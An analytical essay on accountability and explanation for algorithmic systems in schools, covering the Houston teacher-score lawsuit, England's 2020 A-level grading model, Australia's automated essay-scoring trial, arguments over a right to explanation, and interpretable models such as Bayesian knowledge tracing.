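In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computerised societies, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits them for machine learning. One is the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who should answer for a particular harm. The other three are that people treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

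Suppose an early-warning system does not flag a boy who then fails the year. The vendor says the district chose the flagging threshold and supplied incomplete attendance records. The district says it relied on the vendor's tests, and that teachers are supposed to notice struggling pupils anyway. The boy's teacher had 150 pupils and assumed he was doing fine because the system had not flagged him. These explanations may all be true, but they leave the boy's parents with nobody to question.

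Webb and colleagues say that the creators of machine-learning systems should be accountable for bias and lack of transparency, but the organisations that use these systems also make decisions they should answer for. In Nevada, Infinite Campus can reasonably answer for how well the GRAD score predicts graduation, but the state decided to give extra money only for pupils in the lowest fifth. Constantino argues in *Accountable AI* that accountability requires looking at the obligations of both deployers and developers, who each have duties under the European Union's AI Act.

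Accountability can sensibly be divided according to what each party controls. The vendor answers for the model and its testing, the district for the decision to use it and for the consequences attached to a score, and the teacher for what she did with the information she had. This only works if the district can examine what it has bought. It therefore has to obtain test results, access to the data and a right to audit before it signs the contract, because afterwards the vendor has little reason to grant them.

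### Signing off what a teacher can't check

When many people share responsibility for a decision, institutions often have one person give the final approval. For example, software proposes a grade or a flag, and a teacher approves it. This helps only if the teacher can form her own view. She can check a suggested essay grade by reading the essay, but if she is given a risk score that combines 70 data points using secret weights, she can only compare it with her impression of the pupil. She may notice that the score looks odd, but she can't find the mistake.

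Even when a teacher is able to check the outputs, she may not have time to check them all. Suppose a scoring engine marks 200 essays and gets 10 of them wrong. If she reads 20 at random before approving the whole batch, she will on average come across one of the errors and approve the other nine without seeing them.

The teacher is likely to take on the blame without gaining any control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The teacher also has a reason to go along with the software. If she overrules a flag and the pupil fails, she will have to explain herself, but if she follows a wrong flag, she can blame the system.

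Explanations may make the teacher's position worse. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead people about who is responsible and who is in control. If the screen showed the teacher a few reasons beside each flag, an investigator might later conclude that she had everything she needed to judge it, even if the reasons had little to do with how the model worked. Her sign-off is meaningful only if she has time to look at the underlying work and can overrule the system without being penalised.

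### Proving that everyone got the same rule

In a talk on *Accountable Algorithms*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll starts with someone who suspects that an automated decision went wrong. This person has little recourse because the algorithm or some of its inputs may be secret. An oversight body that wants to know whether the operator followed an acceptable policy has a similar problem.

Webb and colleagues recommend a design with three layers, which they take from Kroll's doctoral thesis, also called *Accountable Algorithms*. In a scoring system, it would work like this:

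- The *recording* layer logs what the engine does and every change to it, for example an update on 3 March.
- The *analysis* layer compares the log with the engine's performance, and might show that short essays have lost half a mark on average since that date.
- The *responsibility* layer identifies who made the update and whether it made the marking better or worse.

In Bovens's terms, this design identifies the actor and gathers the evidence. Someone still has to set up a forum.

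The thesis is also about a harder problem, which is how an authority can prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, developed the idea for lawyers. The method relies on two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. It fixes a value without showing it, and the sender can't change the value later. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) sets out the steps of the protocol, which Ana's college could use as follows:

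1. Before making any predictions, the college publishes a commitment to its three parameters (10, 0.5 and 0.3).
2. For each student, it calculates the prediction and makes commitments to the inputs and the output. Ana's are 40, 50 and 45.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed parameters, applied to the committed inputs, give the committed output. The commitments and proofs go into a public log that nobody can alter.
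4. The college opens Ana's own envelopes for her. She sees her two scores and her prediction, and a program checks the proof and confirms that it refers to the parameters from step 1.

Ana then knows that the college used the same formula for everyone and fixed it before making any predictions. Kroll and colleagues call this property *procedural regularity*. The college couldn't keep such a simple formula secret for long, because Ana and two classmates could normally pool their scores and solve three equations for the three parameters. A model with thousands of parameters would be much harder to reconstruct.

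Kroll applied the method to the American visa lottery, where applicants also need to know that the draw was honest, so the protocol generates random numbers in a way that others can verify. An exam board could do the same for a language model that picks marks at random according to their probabilities.

The proof wouldn't reveal that a clerk had typed 40 instead of 70, though Ana might notice the mistake when she opened her envelopes. It also doesn't show that the rule is good, since a formula that marks essays by length would pass every check. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* reports that Kroll's informal analysis of the protocol considered only misbehaviour by the authority, and that later analysis found that any subject could falsely accuse the authority of cheating. An exam board could hardly use the protocol in that form, because any of its thousands of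 disappointed candidates could make such an accusation.

Webb and colleagues date Kroll's thesis to 2012, but Kroll defended it on 21 August 2015, according to a notice that Gotsis (2015) sent to a Princeton mailing list. They also report that accountability for the visa lottery would need a computational overhead of only 0.12%, without saying what this is a percentage of. The figure makes more sense as a share of some larger cost, such as that of running the whole lottery, than as a share of the bare calculation, because producing a zero-knowledge proof normally takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

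A school should expect a larger overhead for machine learning. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes zero-knowledge proofs about how a company trained its model. The researchers had reached logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of model, and said the cryptographic overhead still had to fall a lot.

### Houston's secret scores

Two disputes help to test whether accountability is the reverse of explainability. Both were about statistical models designed by specialists, not machine learning in the usual sense, so nobody could blame the opacity on a huge neural network.

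From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which the company SAS calculated with its EVAAS software. The software compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to get an index, and the district counted teachers with an index below −2 as ineffective. An expert for the teachers pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 did not differ meaningfully, although they fell into different categories.

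The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It didn't come close to that target, but between 20% and 26% of those teachers left in each of the three years to 2014. Nine teachers and their union sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith found that SAS treated its software as a trade secret and wouldn't show it to the teachers or even the district. The district did not audit the scores and conceded that any teacher who tried to replicate her own score would fail. The teachers' expert also couldn't replicate the scores, despite having much greater access to the code. If a score was wrong, the district wouldn't correct it promptly, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which could change everyone else's results.

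The district had given the teachers some explanation: an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students who counted towards their scores. Smith decided that this wasn't enough, relying on an earlier case in which an agency dismissed two air traffic controllers for drug use after their urine samples had been destroyed. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to cross-examine its director, but they couldn't test the samples themselves. The Houston teachers likewise knew roughly how the scores worked but couldn't check any of them.

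Smith let only one of the four claims go forward:

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Teachers couldn't get enough information to challenge a dismissal (procedural due process) | Survived |
| The scores had no rational connection to the goal of effective teaching (substantive due process) | Dismissed |
| The system was too vague to tell teachers how to do better (substantive due process) | Dismissed |
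| The district made supervisors bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores (equal protection) | Dismissed |

The claim about rationality failed because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". For the surviving claim, Smith treated a score as accurate if SAS had followed its own algorithm with the right data, whether or not the score measured good teaching. The teachers could therefore argue at trial for a right to check the calculation, but not for a right to a good measure. Smith had only refused to decide the surviving claim in the district's favour without a trial, and had not ruled that the district violated the constitution.

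The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. Loewus reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal. The teachers' union announced the end of value-added dismissals in Houston, but according to its press release, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the ban applies only as long as a teacher can't independently test or challenge the score. The local union's president said the ban ended the practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

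In Houston, being able to trace a decision back to a person wasn't enough for accountability. In at least four cases, the superintendent had recommended a dismissal and the board had accepted it, so the teachers knew whom to hold responsible, but they couldn't show that a score was wrong. Kroll's method might have partly helped, because SAS could have proved that it had calculated every score by the same formula without revealing the trade secret. The teachers would still have had to trust the data, including the results of other teachers' students.

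The opinion also gives some evidence that human sign-off is a weak safeguard when the institution has already made clear which answer it wants. The district argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith thought "it beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the number the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers.

### England's published formula

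In 2020, students in England could find out how the state had calculated their grades, but the system was still abandoned. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. For A-levels, the exams on which most university offers depend, teachers sent in a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed a model to standardise the results. It had consulted on the general approach in the spring, and it published the details in an interim report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day the students got their grades.

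The model first worked out how many of each grade a school should get in a subject:

share of a grade = past share + *r* × (share expected from this year's students − share expected from past students)

The past share came from the school's results in the previous three years. The expected shares came from the students' earlier exam results, usually at 16, and *r* was the proportion of this year's students for whom those results were available. Suppose 10% of a school's past students received an A*, 12% of this year's students and 7% of the past students would be expected to get one based on their earlier results, and *r* is 0.8. This year's share of A* grades is then 10% + 0.8 × (12% − 7%) = 14%, or about four in a group of 30 students.

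The model gave those four A*s to the four students at the top of the teachers' ranking. The fifth could get an A at best, even if her teachers had submitted an A* for her and her work deserved one. Ofqual also made a national adjustment, which could move some grades. The teachers' grades counted fully only in groups of five or fewer, and partly in groups of up to about 15, because the statistics were too unreliable for groups that small.

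The final grade was lower than the teachers' grade in 39.1% of cases. It was one grade lower in 35.6% of cases, two lower in 3.3% and three lower in 0.2%. The teachers had been generous, and under their grades the proportion of A-level entries with an A or A* would have risen from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%, so a lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. But the model could not identify which students the teachers had overrated. Its rule for small groups also favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. The proportion of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

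A student who disagreed with her grade couldn't appeal herself. Her school could appeal if the exam board had used the wrong data or made an administrative error, or if the school could show that its past results were a poor guide to that year's students. Nobody could appeal against the ranking, although a student could complain of bias or discrimination. Two days before the results, the government promised that schools could also appeal on the basis of mock exams. Ofqual published the rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. Her only other option was to sit the exam in the autumn, after most university courses had started.

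On 17 August, after days of protest, Ofqual and the government abandoned the calculated grades. Each student received the teachers' grade, or the calculated one if it was higher.

The grades were easy to explain by the standards of this field. England's students had the formula, and the fifth student's school could tell her that the model had allowed it four A* grades and that she was ranked fifth, which would be true and understandable. But she had no hearing in which to argue that it was unfair to limit her grade by the results of older students. Houston's teachers could get a hearing but not the material to use in it. Bovens treats explaining as one element of accountability, which fits the two disputes better than the idea that explanation is the reverse of accountability.

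Publishing the formula helped others hold Ofqual to account. Journalists and statisticians could see within hours why small classes did better. If Ofqual had released the details earlier, as the House of Commons Education Committee urged in July, they might have objected before any student received a grade.

The political consequences fell more heavily on officials than on ministers. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned on 25 August, and the government announced the next day that the education department's most senior civil servant would leave. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept his job for another year, although he had directed Ofqual in March to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, and the model did so. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that "a mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

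## Arguments for and against requiring explanations

The dispute over England's grades showed that an explanation isn't enough to make a system accountable, but people disagree about whether schools and exam boards should have to give one. Supporters offer at least five arguments, and a school would have to provide quite different things depending on which one is accepted. Critics think that a well-tested system needs no explanation, or that nobody asks as much of human markers.

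### Contesting a decision

The most familiar argument has three premises:

1. People should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them.
2. To contest a decision, a person has to show that something is wrong with it.
3. She can't show this unless she knows the reasons for the decision.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, introduces an interview with the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh by saying that people who get little or no reason for a decision have no basis to object. It follows that whoever makes a serious decision has to give reasons.

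The third premise is false for a lot of marking. A student who thinks her essay deserved a 4 rather than a 3 can ask for another examiner to read it. Texas schools got thousands of scores raised this way without first finding out why the original scores were low.

The claim that students need an explanation to challenge a decision is much more plausible for predictions than for marks. A second person can re-mark an essay if it still exists, but nobody can re-mark a prediction that a student will fail physics, because she hasn't taken the exam. If the prediction relied on a physics score with a typing error, she could find the error only if the college showed her the data it had used. She would also need to know how much that score counted to tell whether the error mattered.

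A false explanation can be worse for a student than none. If a college tells a student that she was marked down for weak evidence, when its system was responding to length, she would spend her appeal defending her evidence. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) calls it fundamentally unethical to give people a simplified description of a complex system to increase their trust if they can't understand its limitations.

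### What the model leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system doesn't need to be interpretable if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust it. They give the example of software that prevents aircraft collisions. They see a need for interpretability when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that the goal developers gave the computer omits something people care about. For example, an early-warning system might predict on-time graduation very well, but a pupil can graduate on time without having learned much.

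Webb and colleagues apply this to education:

1. If developers can't state everything they want from a system, they can't test whether it does all of it.
2. Nobody can ever completely state what learning is, or what a good assessment of it would be.
3. Mistakes in education can have serious consequences.

They conclude that when the consequences are serious, people must be able to see into the system to notice what it leaves out. They do not defend the second premise, but it is plausible, because an essay can be good in a way that no mark scheme anticipated.

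The incomplete formalisation of a task is a weak reason to require explanations, because an explanation covers what the model uses and the reader still has to work out what is missing. Incompleteness also affects exams that people mark, and machine learning may handle it better than written rules do, because a model can imitate judgements that nobody can put into words. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) repeats the claim that an incomplete formalisation makes direct validation impossible. That claim is too strong, since teachers can compare a model's choices with their own even if they can't define good writing.

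Webb and colleagues could reply that such a comparison covers only the essays students have written so far. Christodoulou and Wheadon warn about "washback", the effect of a test on teaching. If a system rewards long-windedness, they say, teachers will eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. Someone who could see that a model responds to length could predict this, while a test on last year's essays might not reveal the problem. A tester who ran padded essays through the system would also find the fault, but she would have to think of trying it.

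### Finding errors and bias

Schools ought to find and correct the errors and biases in the systems they use. If they can do this only by understanding how the systems work, they need explanations. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) states that people can debug and audit models only through interpretability.

Bias in a machine-learning system can be found without an explanation of how the system works. *Interpretability and Explainability* credits explanation methods with the discovery that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, could be racially biased. But the news organisation ProPublica got its best-known result in 2016 by comparing defendants' scores with their later criminal records. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The education magazine Tes cites a study by Johnson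 and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm "appeared to be treating different race/ethnicity groups differently", and warns that a black box can hide such a problem. An exam board, or anyone else with the marks and the students' backgrounds, can look for it by comparing marks between groups, without knowing how the algorithm works.

Comparisons like these reveal faults but not their causes. If a scoring engine gives second-language students lower marks than human markers do, developers must find out whether spelling, sentence length or something else is causing the gap before they can fix it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people who can interpret a model's results process the data better in the next round, which produces a more accurate model. This is a good reason to give developers and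 auditors an explanation, but it doesn't establish that every student is entitled to one.

### Students as people who plan their lives

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what students are owed and not from what explanations achieve for the system. On the view of rights she adopts, people have a right to something if they need it to protect an important interest from a serious threat, and if the protection doesn't cost too much. Her argument goes like this:

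1. People have an important interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that they did not choose to join.
2. Opaque decisions seriously threaten this interest.
3. People need explanations of the rules to protect it. A causal explanation covers how a rule led to the decision, and a normative one covers why the rule is justified.
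4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.

The first premise applies well to schools, because children have to attend and can't choose who marks their exams. If a school gives out places on a summer course by risk score, a pupil who knows that absences affect her score can attend more often, or point out that she missed March because she was in hospital.

*No right to an explanation* argues that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, or to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions. One difficulty for Vredenburgh is that some good judgements don't follow a rule that anyone could state beforehand. An examiner may discover what is original about an essay only while reading it. If a college marked only by rules it could announce in advance, its marks would be easier to explain but probably less accurate. Students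 can also adapt to a rule in unwelcome ways, such as by padding their essays once they know that length counts.

Neither difficulty defeats the case for requiring explanations. Pupils can use even a partial account of the rules to plan, such as the main criteria and what the school does with the result. If a marking rule would stop working once it was published, it was probably measuring the wrong thing. Cheating detection is an exception, because a school can have good reason to keep its exact methods from the people it is trying to catch.

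In a related argument, the philosopher Seth Lazar holds that the public at large must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it if necessary, according to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*. An exam board would then owe it to voters and journalists, as much as to candidates, to publish its method, even if no student had complained.

### Reasons as part of teaching

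The last argument is specific to education. Teaching aims at understanding, and a mark alone doesn't give students that. Webb and colleagues say that assessment supports learning only if feedback is part of a process of communication through which students come to understand what they have achieved and what to do next. A teacher who marks without giving reasons has therefore done only part of her job, and the same is true of a school that replaces her with software that doesn't give reasons.

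This argument supports giving feedback, though, and feedback can help a student without explaining what produced her mark. Some learning also requires very little explanation. Webb and colleagues themselves ask whether it matters that a student follows a black box's instructions if she learns better that way, and for vocabulary practice it may not. The argument is also weaker after a final exam, since many students will never write for that subject again.

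The best reply is that students also learn from their marks, because they notice what earns them and write accordingly. Comments that praise evidence will lose their effect if length keeps earning higher marks. The comments and the marks have to be based on the same qualities, which a school can check by comparing them over many essays.

### Accuracy, decisions and the double standard

Most of the case against a general requirement comes from four 2019 papers by philosophers and their colleagues. Alex John London, who writes about medical ethics, points out that doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it did. Plausible theories have also led doctors to harmful treatments. London would therefore require rigorous tests of a system's accuracy for a particular use, and thinks that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of more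 accurate tools.

The comparison with medicine works better for some educational systems than for others. An early-warning system's predictions can be checked against what later happens to students, although some correct warnings will look like mistakes because the flagged students were helped successfully. An essay score has no later outcome to check it against, so developers can measure a scoring engine's accuracy only as agreement with human markers, whose own judgement is in question.

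In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and that they should look for the best way to reach those goals, which may not involve understanding the model. This applies well to the argument about bias but less well to Vredenburgh's, because a student can hardly adapt to a rule without knowing something about it.

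Scott Robbins argues that whether a decision needs explaining depends on the decision and its consequences, not on who or what made it. An expulsion needs justifying whether a head teacher or a program proposed it, while a spelling suggestion needs no justification from either. Robbins also argues that if people already know which considerations should settle a decision, they can write them down as rules and don't need machine learning. If they don't know, they can't judge whether the machine used acceptable ones. This last claim goes too far, because a teacher can recognise that handwriting or a pupil's surname shouldn't affect a mark without being able to list everything that should.

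John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. Human brains are opaque too, and the reasons people give for their decisions often don't match what influenced them. Society accepts ordinary reasons from people, such as "her argument was hard to follow", but asks to see the internal workings of machines. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of reasons should be enough for both. In a 2020 book, Christodoulou raised the similar possibility that human markers might be just as much of a black box as AI ones.

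This objection defeats any argument that rests on opacity alone, but it doesn't show that schools should treat human and machine markers alike, since they differ in other ways. An examiner can discuss an essay with a colleague and change her mind. Examiners' quirks also vary, so a harsh examiner affects only the students she marks, whereas a quirk in a national scoring engine affects every student whose writing triggers it. And people know from long experience how examiners go wrong, such as by getting tired or careless. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that when the company No More Marking asked language models to mark essays in the ordinary way, they made "big and inexplicable errors" even when the overall statistics were good. These differences justify more testing and supervision of machines, but not necessarily a full account of how they work. In England,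 Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* calls current models black boxes and confirms that using AI as the only marker breaks Ofqual's rules.

### Australia's scoring trial

Australia had the chance to act on evidence that automated scoring was accurate. Pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 take a national test called NAPLAN, and human markers score about 900,000 pieces of writing on ten criteria, including ideas, cohesion and spelling. Because this takes months, ACARA, the authority that runs the test, tried CRASE, a scoring engine made by Pacific Metrics.

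*NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, by Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, compares an automated scoring engine with experienced markers, using more than 11,000 essays written for 12 tasks. Two groups of markers scored the essays independently. The researchers trained the engine on a separate, more carefully checked set of marks and kept about a third of the essays back to test it. On the first four tasks, the typical correlation was 0.86 between the total scores of two human groups and 0.85 between those of the engine and a human group, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers concluded that the engine was as consistent as experienced markers on 11 of the 12 tasks. Human markers had also found the twelfth difficult.

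The engine met every threshold on all ten criteria for only three tasks. For most of the others, it missed thresholds on one or two criteria, often paragraphing or punctuation. On one persuasive task, expert markers gave about 2% of essays a 5 out of 6 for awareness of audience, and the engine gave none. The samples were also too small to show whether the engine treated some groups of students differently, and anyone who relies on accuracy has to answer that question.

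To test whether the engine could be tricked, the researchers altered existing essays to make 84 new ones. They expected 46 of these to get undeserved extra marks. The engine raised its score for 11 of them and human markers raised theirs for 10, with five in common. Lazendic and colleagues call the engine resilient, and Webb and colleagues repeat this. But a change in the total counted only if it was greater than four marks, so a trick that reliably earned four would not have counted. Even so, the researchers found that repeating paragraphs in a good but short essay raised the engine's mark and not the human one. They discovered this by thinking of the trick and trying it, without any explanation of the model.

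Knowing how the engine worked helped researchers explain another anomaly, an unusual pattern in how some versions handled spelling. They thought it probably arose because human markers could forgive "cst" for "cat" as a typing slip, while the engine counted it as a misspelling. Outsiders had less information because the engine's 26 features were commercially confidential.

The trial also bears on the argument from teaching. Teachers use NAPLAN's ten separate scores to decide what to work on. In an example from Victoria, about 60% of a school's Year 3 pupils scored 1 for character and setting, where the most common score nationally was 2, so the school should teach that next. In the trial, the engine's ten scores were more closely correlated with one another than the human markers' were. This made little difference to the totals, but it probably made the separate scores less useful for telling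 a weakness in character and setting from one in cohesion. Schools would need better scores to fix that, and disclosing the engine's code wouldn't provide them.

Australia did not adopt the engine. Webb and colleagues blame the vendor's secrecy and attribute this explanation to the Australian Computer Society, but they cite no source. The official statements don't mention secrecy. The Armidale Express reported that education ministers had supported automated marking in principle in September 2017, but they decided against it that December. Their statement, which NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018) quotes, gives no reason and says that further research will inform any change. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* reports that ACARA said the decision was meant to "allay" some stakeholders' concerns.

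Secrecy may have been one of those concerns, but the teachers' union campaigned mostly on other grounds. The NSW Teachers Federation's *Opposition to NAPLAN Online and robot marking grows* (2017) lists claims that machines detect only low-grade features of writing, discriminate against some social groups and encourage regressive teaching. The claims come from Les Perelman, a long-standing opponent of automated scoring, whose *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017) responded to an earlier ACARA study of four engines. The report on the larger trial came out in January 2018, after the ministers had decided. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that a country rejected an accurate system because nobody could explain it. Most of the union's objections were about validity, and ACARA could have answered them better with independent tests on different groups of students than with an explanation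 for each child. Automated marking was still a prospect for Australian schools in 2022, when the University of Sydney's *Robo-marking in Australian schools* (2022) reported calls for national guidelines and an independent advisory body.

### AI judges in English schools

Christodoulou and Wheadon are much more positive about AI, but they have a commercial interest as director of education and chief executive of No More Marking, which sells AI-assisted assessment to schools. In its method, *comparative judgement*, a judge picks the better of two pieces of writing, and software turns many such choices into a ranking and a score for each piece. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two human judges of creative writing agree about 85% of the time, and AI and human judges about 82–83%. They infer that the AI's choices reflect broadly the same qualities that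 people value in children's writing.

Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the AI is nearly as good as a second teacher at matching a teacher's choice. It is less certain that the AI uses the same criteria as teachers. Longer pieces by children are often better, so a program that always picked the longer piece would probably beat 50% too. The article doesn't compare the AI with such a program. It offers other evidence, including that AI scores rise with pupils' age along the curve that earlier research would predict, but the length of children's writing also tends to rise with age. Christodoulou says she can't find a way to trick the AI judges into giving a top mark, but the company has planned and not yet run the kind of adversarial tests that developers use on facial recognition.

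The company's figures give some support to the charge of a double standard. Christodoulou and Wheadon say that most of the big disagreements between people and AI came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. A teacher who marks down untidy writing would rarely give that as her reason. But the company itself decided who was right in these cases, and a review of disagreements can't uncover mistakes that people and AI both make.

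Comparative judgement is also opaque when only people do it, because a teacher picks one of two pieces without having to say why. A school that accepts this from its teachers can't consistently reject AI judges just because they give no reasons. It could still object that nobody had read the child's work. The company's recommended model partly meets that objection, because AI makes only 90% of the judgements and people make the rest, which is enough for a person to see every piece twice.

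In a less encouraging independent test, University of Cambridge researchers found that AI and human marks for university essays fell in the same degree band only 35–63% of the time, depending on the university. The AI pulled marks towards the middle and was too sensitive to length and vocabulary range. These results don't refute No More Marking's, because giving an undergraduate essay a mark is a different task from choosing between two pieces by children. But they show how demanding London's condition is, since a school that relies on accuracy instead of explanations needs evidence for its own task and its own kind of student, and new evidence when the company changes the model.

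### What each argument requires

The five arguments support different duties, and the duties depend on whether the system marks work or predicts something about a student.

| Argument | For an essay mark | For a prediction that a student will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | A second marker who reads the essay | The data the school used and how much they counted |
| What the model leaves out | Human reading, and tests with padded and unusual essays | A list of what the model uses, and a teacher who can overrule it |
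| Finding errors and bias | Comparisons with human marks by group, and access to the model for auditors | Comparisons with actual results by group, and access to the model for auditors |
| Planning one's life | Published criteria that the marks really follow | The rule and the school's reasons for using it |
| Teaching | Comments on the work | Advice on what to study |

An exam board could meet nearly every duty in the middle column with a model that no candidate understands, as long as it paid for human re-marking, published its test results and let independent researchers try to trick the system. Nevada couldn't meet its duties over the GRAD score this way. A pupil's family has no essay for a second examiner to re-mark, and by the time anyone knows whether the prediction was right, the school has already received the money or gone without it. The case for explaining the model itself is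 therefore much stronger for risk scores than for marks.

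## Models that people can read directly

A state could easily explain its risk scores if it calculated them with a formula that a principal can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should generally use interpretable models like this, in which the calculation itself is the explanation. She objects to the common practice of building a black box and then adding a second model to explain it. The first model would be unnecessary if the second always matched it. Otherwise, some of the second model's explanations are false, and a person reading one can't tell whether it is false.

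Complicated models also need more data, which creates more chances for data-entry errors. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses over 130 factors, so if 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of defendants will have an error in their record. At the same error rate, a system with 70 data points, like Nevada's, would have errors in the records of about half of all pupils. A readable formula also makes it easier to take into account information missing from the data. A teacher who knows that a pupil is looking after a sick parent can see whether the formula already counts the pupil's absences, and avoid counting them twice.

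Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less accurately, which is the usual objection to them. When the data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of absences, simple and complex models often perform about equally well, according to Rudin. In one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. Rudin's explanation is that a limited set of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and at least one of them is probably simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. It also applies better to Nevada's GRAD score than to the Texas scoring engine, which scores essays rather than data in a table.

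Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more work to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests two possible rules. The stricter would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* restates the strict rule so that the organisation has to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Hardly anyone could do that, because failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists. The milder rule is more practical for schools, since it forces a vendor to try an interpretable model and lets the buyer decide whether the black box's extra accuracy is worth having.

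### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Tutoring software is a good place to test Rudin's claim, because developers have used a readable model there since the 1990s and researchers have spent a decade comparing it with neural networks. The model, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), estimates the probability that a student has mastered a skill and updates the estimate after every answer. It treats mastery as all or nothing, so an estimate of 0.4 means there is a 40% chance that the student has mastered the skill, not that the student knows 40% of it.

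Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out the model and its variants. The classic version has four parameters for each skill:

- *Initial mastery* is the probability that a student has the skill before the first exercise.
- *Slip* is the probability that a student who has the skill answers wrongly.
- *Guess* is the probability that a student who lacks the skill answers correctly.
- The *learning rate* is the probability that a student who lacks the skill acquires it during one exercise.

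Write *m* for the current estimate of mastery, *s* for slip, *g* for guess and *t* for the learning rate. The software first uses the answer to revise the estimate, which gives *r*:

after a correct answer, *r* = *m*(1 − *s*) / [*m*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)*g*]

after a wrong answer, *r* = *ms* / [*ms* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the exercise:

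new *m* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*t*

Suppose Maya starts practising adding fractions, with an initial mastery of 0.4, a slip of 0.1, a guess of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1. To get the first answer right, she could either have the skill and not slip (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or lack it and guess correctly (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). The first case accounts for 0.36 of the total 0.48, so *r* is 0.75, and the learning step raises it to 0.75 + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.775.

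If she gets it wrong, she either slipped (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04) or lacked the skill and failed to guess (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). This makes *r* 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, and the learning step raises it to about 0.17. Further answers would change the estimate like this:

| Maya's answers so far | Estimated mastery |
|---|---|
| None | 0.400 |
| Right | 0.775 |
| Right, right | 0.945 |
| Right, right, right | 0.989 |
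| Right, right, wrong | 0.716 |
| Wrong | 0.169 |

Many tutoring programs let a student move on when the estimate reaches 0.95. Two right answers leave Maya just short of that, and a third takes her past it. Her teacher can check this with a calculator and can also question the assumptions. More than half of the 0.17 after a wrong answer comes from the learning step, which is based on the assumption that one in ten students who lack the skill will learn it from any exercise, including one they got wrong. A teacher who has watched Maya repeat the same mistake might well disagree with that assumption.

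### What the four numbers don't show

The teacher can see that the guess parameter is 0.2, but not why it has that value. Developers usually fit the parameters with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It starts from rough values, uses them to estimate when each past student had mastered the skill, recalculates the parameters from those estimates, and repeats these steps until the values barely change. It produces a single number for each parameter, without showing how uncertain that number is.

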